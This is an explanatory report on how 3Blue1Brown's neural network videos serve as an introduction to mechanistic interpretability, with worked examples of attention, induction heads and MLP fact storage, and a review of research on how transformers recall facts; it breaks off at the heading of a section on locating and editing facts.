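# 3Blue1Brown's neural network series as an introduction to mechanistic interpretability

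## What the series covers and how AI safety courses use it

3Blue1Brown is Grant Sanderson's YouTube channel about mathematics, best known for its animations. Its series on neural networks began in 2017 with a network that reads handwritten digits, and since 2024 it has covered large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. According to *About the Channel*, Sanderson started the videos and the animation software as side projects at the end of a degree in mathematics and computer science at Stanford, then made lessons for the online school Khan Academy, mostly on multivariable calculus. The channel has been Sanderson's main work since the end of 2016. Sanderson is a mathematics teacher rather than an AI researcher, and the series explains neural networks mainly through geometry and arithmetic.

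AI safety courses assign parts of 3Blue1Brown's neural network series to newcomers, some of whom go on to mechanistic interpretability, the research that tries to explain what a neural network does from its internal computations. This research is needed because engineers design a model's framework but don't choose the numbers inside it. An automatic procedure adjusts hundreds of billions of them until the output improves. Sanderson and Sun (2024) conclude in *Large Language Models explained briefly*, a lesson Justin Sun adapted as text, that this makes it incredibly hard to understand why a model makes the exact predictions it does. *Understanding LLMs*, an introductory post on the field's findings, describes the task as reverse engineering a model's knowledge and algorithms, and places it closer to biology or neuroscience than to computer science. Unlike a biologist, who can't measure every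 quantity in a cell, a researcher with a copy of a model can read every number in it exactly. But the numbers alone don't explain what the model does, so the researcher still has to experiment, much as a biologist does.

### The lessons in order

The first four videos in 3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks* series date from October and November 2017, according to the channel's website. Chapter 1 introduces a network that recognises handwritten digits. Its input is the brightness of each pixel in a 28-by-28 image, which makes 784 values. Two middle layers of 16 numbers each follow, and the output is ten numbers, one for each possible digit.

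Chapter 2 explains how such a network is trained to give the right answers. The network starts with random settings. A cost function combines its errors on the training examples into a single number, which is high when the answers are bad. Gradient descent uses the slope of the cost for each setting, which shows whether a small increase or decrease would lower the cost and how steeply. It adjusts all the settings slightly in the direction that lowers the cost fastest, and repeats this many times. The two November videos cover backpropagation, the algorithm that computes those slopes efficiently by working backwards from the output. One explains it mostly with pictures and the other with calculus.

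Chapter 5 came out on 1 April 2024, more than six years after the previous instalment, and lays out the overall structure of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current LLMs. Chapter 6 followed a week later and explains attention, the operation that passes information between positions in a text. Chapter 7 was released on 31 August 2024. *How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) works through a toy example of how one part of a transformer could store the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball, then introduces superposition, the idea that a model can represent more features than it has dimensions. This chapter is the closest to interpretability research, and in the video Sanderson credits the layout to a conversation with Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind.

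The short introduction to LLMs, from 20 November 2024, is the latest of these lessons, but the website places it before chapter 5 to lay the foundation for the transformer lessons. Chapter 7 assumes only the two chapters before it, or a basic sense of what a transformer is. The 2017 videos still help because, as Sanderson points out, the block that chapter 7 explains has the same structure as the digit network.

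Chapter numbers differ between the website and the video titles, which can confuse anyone following a syllabus. The website counts a written lesson, "Analyzing our neural network", as chapter 3, so the backpropagation lessons there are chapters 4 and 5. The first transformer video also has "chapter 5" in its title. This report uses the numbers in the video titles, where chapters 1 to 4 are the 2017 videos and chapters 5 to 7 are the transformer videos.

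### The ideas that everything else rests on

A vector is a list of numbers. If it has two or three numbers, you can draw it as an arrow. The vectors inside GPT-3, the OpenAI model whose dimensions Sanderson uses throughout, have 12,288 numbers, too many to picture, but their lengths and angles are calculated in the same way.

The most important piece of that arithmetic is the dot product. To compute it, multiply two vectors entry by entry and add up the results:

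a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … = |a| |b| cos θ

Here |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors and θ is the angle between them. For example, the direction (0.6, 0.8) has length one. Its dot product with (3, 4) is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, the full length of (3, 4), because the two point the same way. With (4, −3) it is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, because they are perpendicular, and with (−3, −4) it is −5. The dot product with a direction of length one therefore measures how far a vector extends along that direction. It depends on the vector's length as well as its alignment, so (6, 8) gives 10 even though it points the same way as (3, 4). In chapter 7, Sanderson and Sun treat a dot product of one as "this vector encodes the first name Michael" and openly set aside what a larger value would mean.

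A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying a vector by it means taking the dot product of the vector with each row. If the rows are (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, −0.6) and (1, 1), then the vector (3, 4) becomes (5, 0, 7), with one output for each row. Chapter 7 suggests thinking of each row as a question about the vector and the dot product as the answer. This is useful because much of interpretability is trying to find out what the questions are.

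The numbers in these tables are called weights. Together with a few others, such as the biases that a network adds after multiplying, they make up the model's parameters. Training sets the parameters, and they stay fixed when the model is in use. The digit network has 784 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 × 10 = 12,960 weights and 42 biases, for a total of 13,002 parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion. Newcomers easily confuse parameters with activations, which are the values in the vectors that flow through the model and change with every input.

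A layer is one stage of processing. In the digit network it consists of a matrix multiplication followed by a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Without that function, stacking layers would add nothing, because multiplying by two matrices in a row is equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix. A transformer alternates between two kinds of layer, attention and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), and GPT-3 has 96 of each.

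Before any of this can start, the model's software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a large learned table. That vector is the token's embedding. Directions in the space of embeddings can carry meaning. In Sanderson's standard example, subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "woman" gives a vector that acts as a direction for gender. Adding it to the embedding of "uncle" gives a result close to the embedding of "aunt".

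The model predicts the next token by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To produce a longer text, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again. Chatbots use the same loop. In the short introduction, Sanderson and Sun explain that developers write a text in which a user talks to an AI assistant, insert what the real user typed, and let the model continue with the assistant's lines. Because the software picks tokens partly at random, it sometimes chooses less likely ones, so the same question can get different answers even though the model's own calculations are deterministic.

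Training uses the same task. The model gets a passage without its last word, and backpropagation then adjusts every parameter to make the true last word a little more probable and the others a little less. The introduction estimates that a person reading nonstop would need over 2,600 years to get through GPT-3's training text, and that someone doing a billion additions and multiplications a second would need well over 100 million years to do the operations involved in training the largest models.

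### The promised chapter on training, and the 2026 videos

At the end of chapter 7, Sanderson said the next chapter would be about training and would cover the cost function used for language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and scaling laws. That chapter has not come out in the form he described. The work that followed almost two years later grew out of the cost function alone. Sanderson explains in his newsletter on *Reinventing Entropy* that in April 2026 he planned a single video on cross-entropy, which takes up one line of code in the training of an LLM. Two months later, it had become a three-part series on information theory under the motto "compression is intelligence".

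The first part, Sanderson's *Reinventing Entropy* (2026), appeared on 7 June and is about how far language can be compressed. The question goes back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The video describes how Shannon had his wife Betty repeatedly guess the next letter of a book to estimate how predictable English is, a story retold in Boing Boing's *How Claude Shannon used his wife as a language model in 1950*. Predictable text needs fewer bits to store, which connects compression to models that predict tokens.

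On 16 July the second part followed, Sanderson's *But what is Cross-Entropy?* (2026), about the cost of compressing data with a wrong model of the probabilities. A small example shows what that means. Suppose three words can come next, with true probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. An ideal code spends −log₂ p bits on a word of probability p, so 1, 2 and 2 bits here, and the average is 1.5 bits. This is the entropy, and no code can do better on average. Now suppose someone believes that the probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Their code spends 2, 2 and 1 bits, and since the words still turn up at their true rates, the average is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 1 = 1.75 bits. That is the cross-entropy:

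H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x)

where p is the true distribution and q the believed one. The extra quarter of a bit is the price of the wrong belief, and it shrinks to zero only when q equals p.

Nobody knows p for a language model, but samples from it are enough, and the training text supplies them. The loss at each step is −log₂ q for the token that came next, so it is 3 bits if the model gave that token a probability of 1/8 and 1 bit if it gave it 1/2. Averaged over enough text, this loss approximates the cross-entropy. Interpretability researchers also use it when they replace part of a model with a simplified version, measuring how much the model's predictions worsen by how much the loss rises.

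The cost function has its own lesson, but RLHF has only a short passage in the 2024 introduction, which explains that workers flag unhelpful or problematic outputs and that their corrections further change the parameters. The series has no lesson on scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and its size, data and computing power. The third part of the 2026 set is not yet in the website's sequence, which goes directly from the cross-entropy lesson to a guest video by Welch Labs about AI images and videos.

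### What courses and reading lists assign

An AI safety reading group at MIT gives the series its fullest endorsement. The group's *Week 0*, an optional, self-paced preparation for its sessions, uses chapters 1 to 6 as the main resource and estimates the time needed at about two hours. Participants should afterwards be able to explain at a high level how neural networks are trained and describe the basic architecture of a transformer. The organisers say a solid understanding of the playlist is "fully sufficient" for both objectives. Four optional resources offer deeper coverage, ranging from a five-minute explainer to a 150-minute video in which Andrej Karpathy builds backpropagation in code.

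The assignment ends with attention and leaves out chapter 7. This is defensible given the stated objectives, since chapter 5 already shows where the MLP layers sit. But those layers hold about two thirds of GPT-3's parameters, and chapter 7 introduces features and superposition. Participants who watch only the assigned chapters see how a transformer is built but don't learn the main reason it is hard to interpret.

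Others use less of the series. NAISI, another AI safety group, includes only chapters 1 and 2 in its list of technical basics, and covers language models with other material, such as an hour-long introductory talk. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* is a free 30-hour course that includes mechanistic interpretability. BlueDot expects applicants to know the basics of how developers train and fine-tune LLMs, that data, algorithms and computing power drive progress in AI, and that gradient descent optimises a network's reward function. (Chapter 2 teaches the same idea with the sign reversed, as lowering a cost function.) BlueDot recommends its own two-hour course, AI Foundations, to anyone who lacks this background.

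It is unclear how much viewers learn from the videos. "Sufficient" is the judgement of MIT's organisers, who give no test results to support it. Praise from experienced people is easy to find, but they already know the subject, so it is weak evidence of what beginners learn. The software developer Simon Willison, for example, in 2024 called the attention chapter "by far the clearest explanation I've seen of the topic anywhere". None of these courses reports what its participants could do before and after watching.

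These courses all prepare people to follow a discussion. MIT states that its aim is conceptual understanding rather than hands-on expertise. People who train researchers set a different standard. In *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, Nanda and Smith recommend 3Blue1Brown for linear algebra, which Sanderson teaches in a separate series. For neural networks they suggest Karpathy's video, and for transformers they suggest Nanda's own tutorials, where the learner writes a working copy of GPT-2, a small predecessor of GPT-3, and checks it against automatic tests. In their view, someone who can do that basically understands the architecture. Being able to describe a transformer, which is what MIT asks for, would not meet that standard.

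By September 2025 Nanda's advice had become more specific about what a newcomer to the research must be able to do. These are the skills he called essential:

- Linear algebra: thinking fluently in vectors and matrices.
- PyTorch: the Python library in which most researchers write and run neural networks.
- Coding a simple transformer from scratch.
- Activation patching: copying an internal value from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes.
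- Linear probes: training a simple classifier on a model's activations to test whether they carry a given piece of information.
- Sparse autoencoders: using a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Knowing how to train one is not required.
- Maximum activating examples: finding the texts to which a neuron or feature responds most strongly, as a clue to its meaning.
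- An interpretability library: software such as TransformerLens or nnsight, with which one can read and change a model's internal values as it runs.

Nanda wants newcomers to know the four techniques in the middle of the list well enough to program them on a small model. He recommends ARENA, a set of coding tutorials, for much of the practice. He advises taking at most a month for all of this before starting a first small research project because, he argues, the field is experimental and people who only read papers learn it badly. Chapter 7 mentions only one of the four techniques, sparse autoencoders, which Sanderson and Sun offer as a search term along with links to posts on the subject by the AI company Anthropic.

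## How the residual stream and attention heads work

The techniques on Nanda's list all involve reading or changing values inside a transformer, so a newcomer needs to know where those values come from. Chapters 5 and 6 cover most of this. Their written versions are Sanderson and Sun's *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs* (2024) and *Attention in transformers, step-by-step* (2024).

### One position from start to finish

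If each word in the text "A fluffy blue creature" is one token, GPT-3 looks up four embeddings in a table that covers 50,257 tokens and contains 617,558,016 weights. It then adds information about each token's position to that token's embedding. The resulting vector for "creature" doesn't yet reflect the words before it.

The first attention layer brings in information from earlier positions, so the vector can now represent a fluffy blue creature. The MLP layer then processes each position's vector separately. These two steps repeat through all 96 pairs of layers. In Sanderson and Sun's example, a vector that starts as "king" could end up representing a Scottish king who murdered the previous king and is described in Shakespearean language.

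After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into 50,257 scores, one for each token. These scores are the logits, and each is the dot product of the vector with that token's row of the matrix. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

If only three tokens could follow, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials would be 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Chat software can divide the logits by a number called the temperature before taking the exponentials. At a temperature of 2, the same logits give 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so unlikely tokens turn up more often.

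During training, the model predicts the next token from the vector at every position at once, so one passage provides many training examples. When the model generates text, it uses only the prediction from the last position.

### Why it matters that layers add

In Sanderson and Sun's notation, an attention layer computes a change ΔE and adds it to the embedding E. MLP layers add their output in the same way. The written lessons still call the vector an embedding after these additions, but researchers call it the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the Anthropic paper that gave the field much of its vocabulary, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) prefer that name partly because "embedding" suggests that the vector is about the token at its position. Often much of the information in the vector is about something else. For example, when the text of a mystery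 novel stops at "therefore the murderer was", the vector at "was" has to contain whatever the model has extracted about the murderer.

Because every layer adds, the final vector at a position is a sum:

final vector = embedding + all attention head outputs + all MLP outputs

For GPT-3, the sum has 1 + 96 × 96 + 96 = 9,313 terms, leaving biases aside. A logit is a dot product with this sum, so it splits into one contribution from each term. Suppose the logit for "roamed" is 5, with the embedding contributing 0.5, one head 3, an MLP layer 2 and another head −0.5. A researcher asking why the model predicted "roamed" would start with the head that contributed 3. This breakdown is possible only because each layer adds to the vector instead of overwriting it.

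The breakdown covers only direct effects, but a head that contributes nothing directly to a logit can still matter a great deal because a later head uses what it wrote. The 12,288 individual entries of the residual stream also have no special meaning. If the stream were rotated, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model would behave the same, so researchers look for meaning in directions rather than in single entries.

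A further complication is layer normalisation, which the series skips. Before a layer reads the residual stream, this step subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies learned weights and biases. Elhage and colleagues show that everything except the division can be merged into the neighbouring matrices. The divisor depends on the whole vector. If it is 2, a head with a raw contribution of 6 adds 3 to the logit. If removing another component lowers the divisor to 1.5, the same head adds 4, although its own output hasn't changed. For one fixed input the divisor is a fixed number, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the stream as a plain sum. That is only an approximation once a researcher starts removing components.

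### One attention head, worked through

Chapter 6 explains attention with an imagined head that uses adjectives to update the noun after them. At each position, the head multiplies the residual stream by a query matrix and a key matrix, each with 128 rows and 12,288 columns. This produces a query and a key, each 128 numbers long. Sanderson and Sun compare the query at "creature" to the question of whether any adjectives come before it, and they compare each key to a possible answer.

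The head takes the dot product of the query at "creature" with each key and divides by √128, about 11.3. Suppose the scaled scores for "a", "fluffy", "blue" and "creature" are 0, 2, 2 and 0. Softmax turns them into weights:

- e⁰ = 1 and e² ≈ 7.39, so the total is 1 + 7.39 + 7.39 + 1 = 16.78
- "a" and "creature" each get 1 / 16.78 ≈ 0.06
- "fluffy" and "blue" each get 7.39 / 16.78 ≈ 0.44

The lesson mentions the division only as a technical detail that helps numerical stability, but it changes the weights a lot. A scaled score of 2 corresponds to a raw score of 22.6. With raw scores, "a" and "creature" would get weights below one in ten billion. Softmax is nearly flat at such extremes, so gradient descent has hardly any slope to follow.

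In the lesson, the sentence continues with "roamed the verdant forest". The head must not use those words when it updates "creature", because in training the model has to predict "roamed" from that position, and access to the answer would make the task trivial. The model therefore sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights become zero and the rest still add up to one. This step, called masking, lets information move only forward through the text, so the vector at "fluffy" cannot take in information from "creature".

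A third map gives each position a value vector, the information that other positions receive if they attend to it. Suppose the value vectors are two-dimensional: (5, 0) for "fluffy", (0, 5) for "blue", and (0, 0) for the other two positions. The head then adds 0.44 × (5, 0) + 0.44 × (0, 5) = (2.2, 2.2) to the vector at "creature".

The attention weights must add up to one, so raising one word's weight lowers the others. In "a fluffy blue creature", with scores of 0, 2, 2 and 0, "fluffy" gets a weight of 0.44. Without "blue", it gets 0.79. In "a creature" there is no adjective, but the two words still get 0.5 each because a head can't give every word a weight of zero. Elhage and colleagues observed that heads often fall back on a default token with a small value vector, so that a large attention weight moves almost no information. They therefore multiply each weight by the length of the value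 vector before they interpret a pattern.

If the value map were a single matrix it would need 12,288 × 12,288 weights, or 151 million, against 1.6 million for the query matrix. GPT-3 uses two thin matrices instead. One, which Sanderson and Sun call "value down", compresses the vector to 128 numbers, and the other, "value up", expands it again. The price is that one head can write to only 128 of the 12,288 dimensions' worth of directions. With four matrices of equal size per head, the count is:

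- per head: 4 × 12,288 × 128 = 6,291,456
- per layer of 96 heads: 603,979,776
- for all 96 layers: 57,982,058,496

That is about 58 billion parameters, a third of GPT-3's total.

### The same head in researchers' terms

Someone who goes from the video to a paper will find the same mathematics under different names, and twice the other way round.

| In the series | In most research papers |
|---|---|
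| Embedding, at any layer | Residual stream |
| Value-down matrix | Value matrix, W_V |
| Value-up matrix | One head's part of the output matrix, W_O |
| Value down and value up combined | OV circuit, W_O W_V |
| Queries and keys combined | QK circuit, W_Qᵀ W_K |
| Each query has a column in the grid | Each query has a row |
| "Fluffy" attends to "creature" | "Creature" attends to "fluffy" |

The last row is the most likely to cause misunderstandings. Researchers say that the position with the query attends to the position with the key, so attention points backwards in the text and information flows forwards. Masking is a quick way to check the direction, because "fluffy" comes first and so can't attend to "creature". The swapped grid matters when reading attention diagrams, because the masked half is at the bottom left in Sanderson's drawings and at the top right in most papers.

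Papers also tend to describe the value-up step differently, as stacking the 128-number results of all 96 heads into one long vector and multiplying it by a single large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding the products, so heads can be studied one at a time. In the video's description, reproduced in digifella's *Transformer Attention Mechanism Explained* (2026), Sanderson credits their Anthropic paper with the idea of treating the value and output matrices as one combined map.

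The QK circuit determines which positions a head reads from, and the OV circuit determines what the head writes when it attends to them. In the QK circuit, the score between the vector x at the attending position and the vector y at an earlier one is xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K y. The score therefore depends on the two matrices only through their product, and a query has no meaning apart from the keys.

This division can produce errors, which Elhage and colleagues found in the weights of models with a single attention layer. Suppose a head helps complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV circuit then raises the logits of "mind" and "bay". Because the OV circuit has no access to whether the current word is "in" or "at", the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

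### Induction heads, a mechanism that researchers did find

Sanderson and Sun say that the adjective head is made up and that the behaviour of real heads is much harder to work out. The best-known real example is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues discovered in small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A comes up again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B.

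Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, with each word as one token. Two heads in different layers produce the prediction "Dursley":

1. A previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At "Dursley", it adds to the residual stream the information that the preceding token was "Mrs".
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its keys from that information. The query at the second "Mrs" matches the key at "Dursley", so the head attends there, and its OV circuit raises the logit of "Dursley".

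A single head can't do this. Its score depends only on the vectors at two positions, and before any attention has taken place, the vector at "Dursley" contains no information about the word before it. One head has to pass that information to another through the residual stream.

Elhage and colleagues tested the explanation on random tokens repeated in the same order, where knowledge of ordinary language doesn't help, and the heads attended where the theory predicted. The weights also had the mathematical properties expected of matching and copying. Chris Olah, a co-author, later corrected a bug in a diagram. The correction showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to several preceding tokens, so the real circuit was a little more complicated than the two-step account.

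In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) suggested that induction heads might account for most of in-context learning, a model's ability to improve its predictions using the text in front of it, with no change to its parameters. They measured this ability as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. Early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, this difference jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 (0.58 bits), and induction heads formed in the same window. The models also began to make the mistakes one would expect from induction heads. For example, they got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in *Harry Potter*, because each earlier "Mrs" had come before "Dursley".

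To get evidence beyond timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the previous position, which lets one layer do what normally takes two. One-layer models then developed in-context learning that they otherwise never acquire, and deeper models developed it earlier. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. They acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

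The account of copying has held up well. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports induction heads in all eight small open models it examines, with scores of 0.87 to 0.98 on a scale where a random head gets about 0.01. But removing the strongest one had a weak effect in the GPT-2 family, and removing the MLP layer at the same depth did as much damage or more. Other induction heads may take over when one is removed, since *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts 13 to 15 of them in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all the induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences, while removing as many other heads made little difference. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance.

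The broader proposal, that induction heads account for most in-context learning, has weaker support. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. They studied 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Because some heads do both jobs, they removed induction heads while sparing the strongest function vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy on tasks learned from examples no more than removing random heads did. Removing function vector heads while sparing induction heads reduced accuracy sharply. Much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues arises because they measured how far loss falls over a long text, which largely reflects copying rather than learning a task.

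Yin and Steinhardt also saw many function vector heads start out as induction heads during training, which led them to speculate that induction helps models learn the function vector mechanism. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) challenges that idea with a one-billion-parameter model trained without loss on any token that an induction head could predict, which excluded 31.7% of the training data. The model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than a normal model's. On 34 tasks whose answers a model has to produce itself, such as naming a country's capital, it averaged 19.5% against the normal model's 20.6%. When the prompt's examples never contained the right answer, it outperformed the normal model, 22.1% to 15.1%.

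The result is strong evidence against the view that a model must first become good at copying. It doesn't show that induction is irrelevant, since the model still had some weak induction heads and the main comparison used only one training run of each kind. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes another kind of induction head, which copies whole words or concepts rather than single tokens and matters for translating words. Such heads still developed in the model that Şahin and colleagues trained. When Feucht and colleagues removed the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. The original circuit may also be capable of more than exact copying. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that two layers of this kind can weigh partial matches, although the proof doesn't establish what trained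 models use the circuit for.

### How attention has changed since GPT-3

Newer models keep queries, keys and values but use less memory. During generation, the software stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. With GPT-3's design, this takes 2 × 128 numbers per head, or about 2.4 million per token across all layers, and modern contexts are far longer than GPT-3's 2,048 tokens. Barez and colleagues name two common solutions. In grouped-query attention, which Llama 3 uses, several heads share the same keys and values, so groups of eight need an eighth of the storage. DeepSeek-V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed vector for each token and derives the keys and values from it. QK and OV circuits still apply to these models, but heads that share matrices are no longer fully independent.

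Many newer models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, instead of adding position information to the embedding. The attention score then depends on the distance between two tokens as well as their content, so a single fixed matrix no longer describes the QK circuit.

### Coding a small transformer

The best test of whether someone has understood all this is to write a small transformer. The description of the attention video links to Karpathy's lesson on building a GPT from scratch, and Elhage and colleagues provide a set of problems on attention heads with their paper. A few checks catch most mistakes:

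- Changing the last token must leave the outputs at all earlier positions exactly the same. If it doesn't, the mask is wrong.
- The attention weights for each query must add up to one.
- The embedding plus the outputs of all heads and MLP layers must equal the final residual stream, before the last normalisation.
- An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100 tokens should have a loss near ln 100, about 4.6 nats, because it is guessing.

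A good next step is to reproduce an induction head by training a model with two attention layers on random sequences that each appear twice in a row. The length of the repeated sequence has to vary, or a single head could solve the task by always looking back the same distance. The loss can't fall below 4.6 nats on average in the first half, because the tokens are random, but it should drop far lower in the second half. The reader can then set the output of the previous-token head to zero and run the model again. If the loss in the second half climbs back towards 4.6, the model was relying on that head to copy.

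## How an MLP layer could store a fact, and what experiments show

An induction head can only repeat what the text already contains. The prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" doesn't contain the word "basketball", so the model has to get the answer from its parameters. Chapter 7 explains how an MLP layer could supply it.

### The Michael Jordan example in numbers

The example in Sanderson and Sun's lesson depends on four assumptions:

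- Three directions of length one stand for the first name Michael (M), the surname Jordan (J) and basketball (B). The lesson makes them nearly perpendicular, and exact right angles keep the arithmetic simple.
- A vector that encodes a name has a dot product of exactly 1 with that name's direction.
- "Michael" and "Jordan" are separate tokens, and an earlier attention head has already copied "Michael" to the "Jordan" position.
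- Training has produced exactly the row, bias and column that the example needs.

Leaving out everything else it encodes, the vector at "Jordan" is then M + J. The MLP layer processes it in three steps:

1. The layer multiplies the vector by a first matrix and adds a bias to each result. One row of the matrix is M + J, with a bias of −1, so its score is 2 − 1 = 1.
2. The ReLU function turns negative scores into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result, here 1, is the value of one neuron.
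3. The layer multiplies the neuron values by a second matrix, in which each neuron has its own column. It scales each column by the neuron's value and adds them all up. If this neuron's column is B, it contributes 1 × B.

The layer then adds its output to the residual stream, and the vector at "Jordan" becomes M + J + B. Other names leave the neuron at zero:

| Name | Dot product with M + J | After the bias | After ReLU |
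|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Phelps | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alexis Jordan | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alexis Phelps | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The neuron works as an AND gate, active only when both names are present. Its column could also include directions for the Chicago Bulls or the number 23, so one neuron could store several facts about the same person. But the gate depends on the assumption about size. If the vector for Michael Phelps extended 2.5 along M instead of 1, the score would be 1.5, and the neuron would respond more strongly to Phelps than to Jordan.

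With all the rows and columns together, the layer computes

MLP(x) = W↓ ReLU(W↑ x + b↑) + b↓

where W↑ and W↓ are the two matrices and b↑ and b↓ the biases. Many models, including GPT-3, use a smoother function, GELU, in place of ReLU. In GPT-3, W↑ has 49,152 rows, four times the size of the residual stream, and each layer therefore has 49,152 neurons. Ignoring biases, the parameter count is:

- one matrix: 49,152 × 12,288 = 603,979,776
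- both matrices: 1,207,959,552
- all 96 layers: 115,964,116,992

That is about 116 billion of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters.

Sanderson ends the lesson by explaining which parts of his example apply to real models. In every layer of this design, the rows test the incoming vector against directions, and the columns determine what each active neuron adds to it. The single neuron for Michael Jordan is only an illustration. Evidence suggests that single neurons very rarely represent anything so clean, which he connects to superposition. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026), which recommends his video as an introduction to factual recall, uses an idealised Michael Jordan example with a similar warning.

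A single neuron also can't respond to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, another basketball player, without responding to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. If its row is the sum of all four name directions and its bias is −1, both players score 1, but so do both mixed names. Other weights don't solve the problem, because the two players' scores always have the same sum as the two mixed names' scores, so if both players score above zero, at least one mixed name must as well. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calls this the parallelogram constraint. A model can get around it by using a separate neuron for each player or by spreading the work over several layers.

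A layer can, in principle, store many facts this way. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that, with perpendicular embeddings, three neurons for each possible pair of subject and answer are enough for perfect recall. For 1,000 athletes and three sports, that is 9,000 neurons. The proof constructs the weights by hand, so it doesn't show whether training would produce them.

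### Google DeepMind's search for the athletes' sports

Chapter 7 cites *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts by Google DeepMind's interpretability team that searched for this kind of lookup in Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Each prompt gave one example about golf and then asked for an athlete's sport. The researchers kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%, which reduced lucky guesses.

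One of their main methods was activation patching, which chapter 7's layer can illustrate. The neuron's value is 1 when the layer runs on "Michael Jordan" and 0 when it runs on "Michael Phelps". Patching replaces the 0 in the Phelps run with the 1 from the Jordan run, and the model then continues. If it now answers "basketball", the neuron was enough to change the answer. Copying the 0 into the Jordan run tests whether the neuron is necessary for the right answer. Even if the first test changes the answer, the second may not, because another neuron may also add "basketball".

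By patching in values from athletes who play a different sport, the Google DeepMind team traced the recall to three stages:

1. Attention heads in the first two layers bring the parts of the name together at its last token.
2. Five MLP layers, numbered 2 to 6, turn the combined name into a vector from which a linear calculation can read off the sport.
3. Later attention heads, above all one in layer 16, copy the sport from the name to the end of the prompt.

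The team then tested this account by replacing or removing parts of the model. They replaced the later stages with a simple linear readout, built from the layer-16 head and the unembedding, which got 98% of the sports right. Accuracy was still about 85% when they gave the model only the name, removed attention from layer 2 onwards and applied a readout after layer 6. These results support chapter 7's assumptions that attention first joins the names and that MLP layers then look up the fact.

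The single neuron did much worse. Eight months before the video, the team had written down the same gate, ReLU(is_michael + is_jordan − 1), and tested a more realistic version in which many neurons each act as an AND gate and share the work. Three experiments by Google DeepMind contradicted it:

- Cutting the connections between the five MLP layers reduced performance, so the layers build on each other's results instead of working in parallel.
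- If neurons recognised the whole name, the same ones should matter for every fact about Michael Jordan. Across nine facts, the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another.
- In the neurons that directly affect the answer, typically only about 23% of the AND effect came from the neuron's own nonlinear function. Earlier layers had already done the rest.

The team also considered a two-stage process, in which early layers give every name an almost unique code and later layers look up the code. A strict version of this failed too, because information about the sport increased gradually from layer to layer. One neuron in layer 5 responded more to baseball players than to other players, and removing it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also became active on the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External links", so it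 doesn't represent only baseball.

The researchers concluded that they had mostly failed to explain the lookup in terms of individual neurons. The task may be part of the difficulty. You can't tell from the names Tim Duncan and George Brett that one played basketball and the other baseball, so the model has to memorise each case, and there may be no simple rule or meaningful intermediate step to find.

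### Locating a fact and editing it

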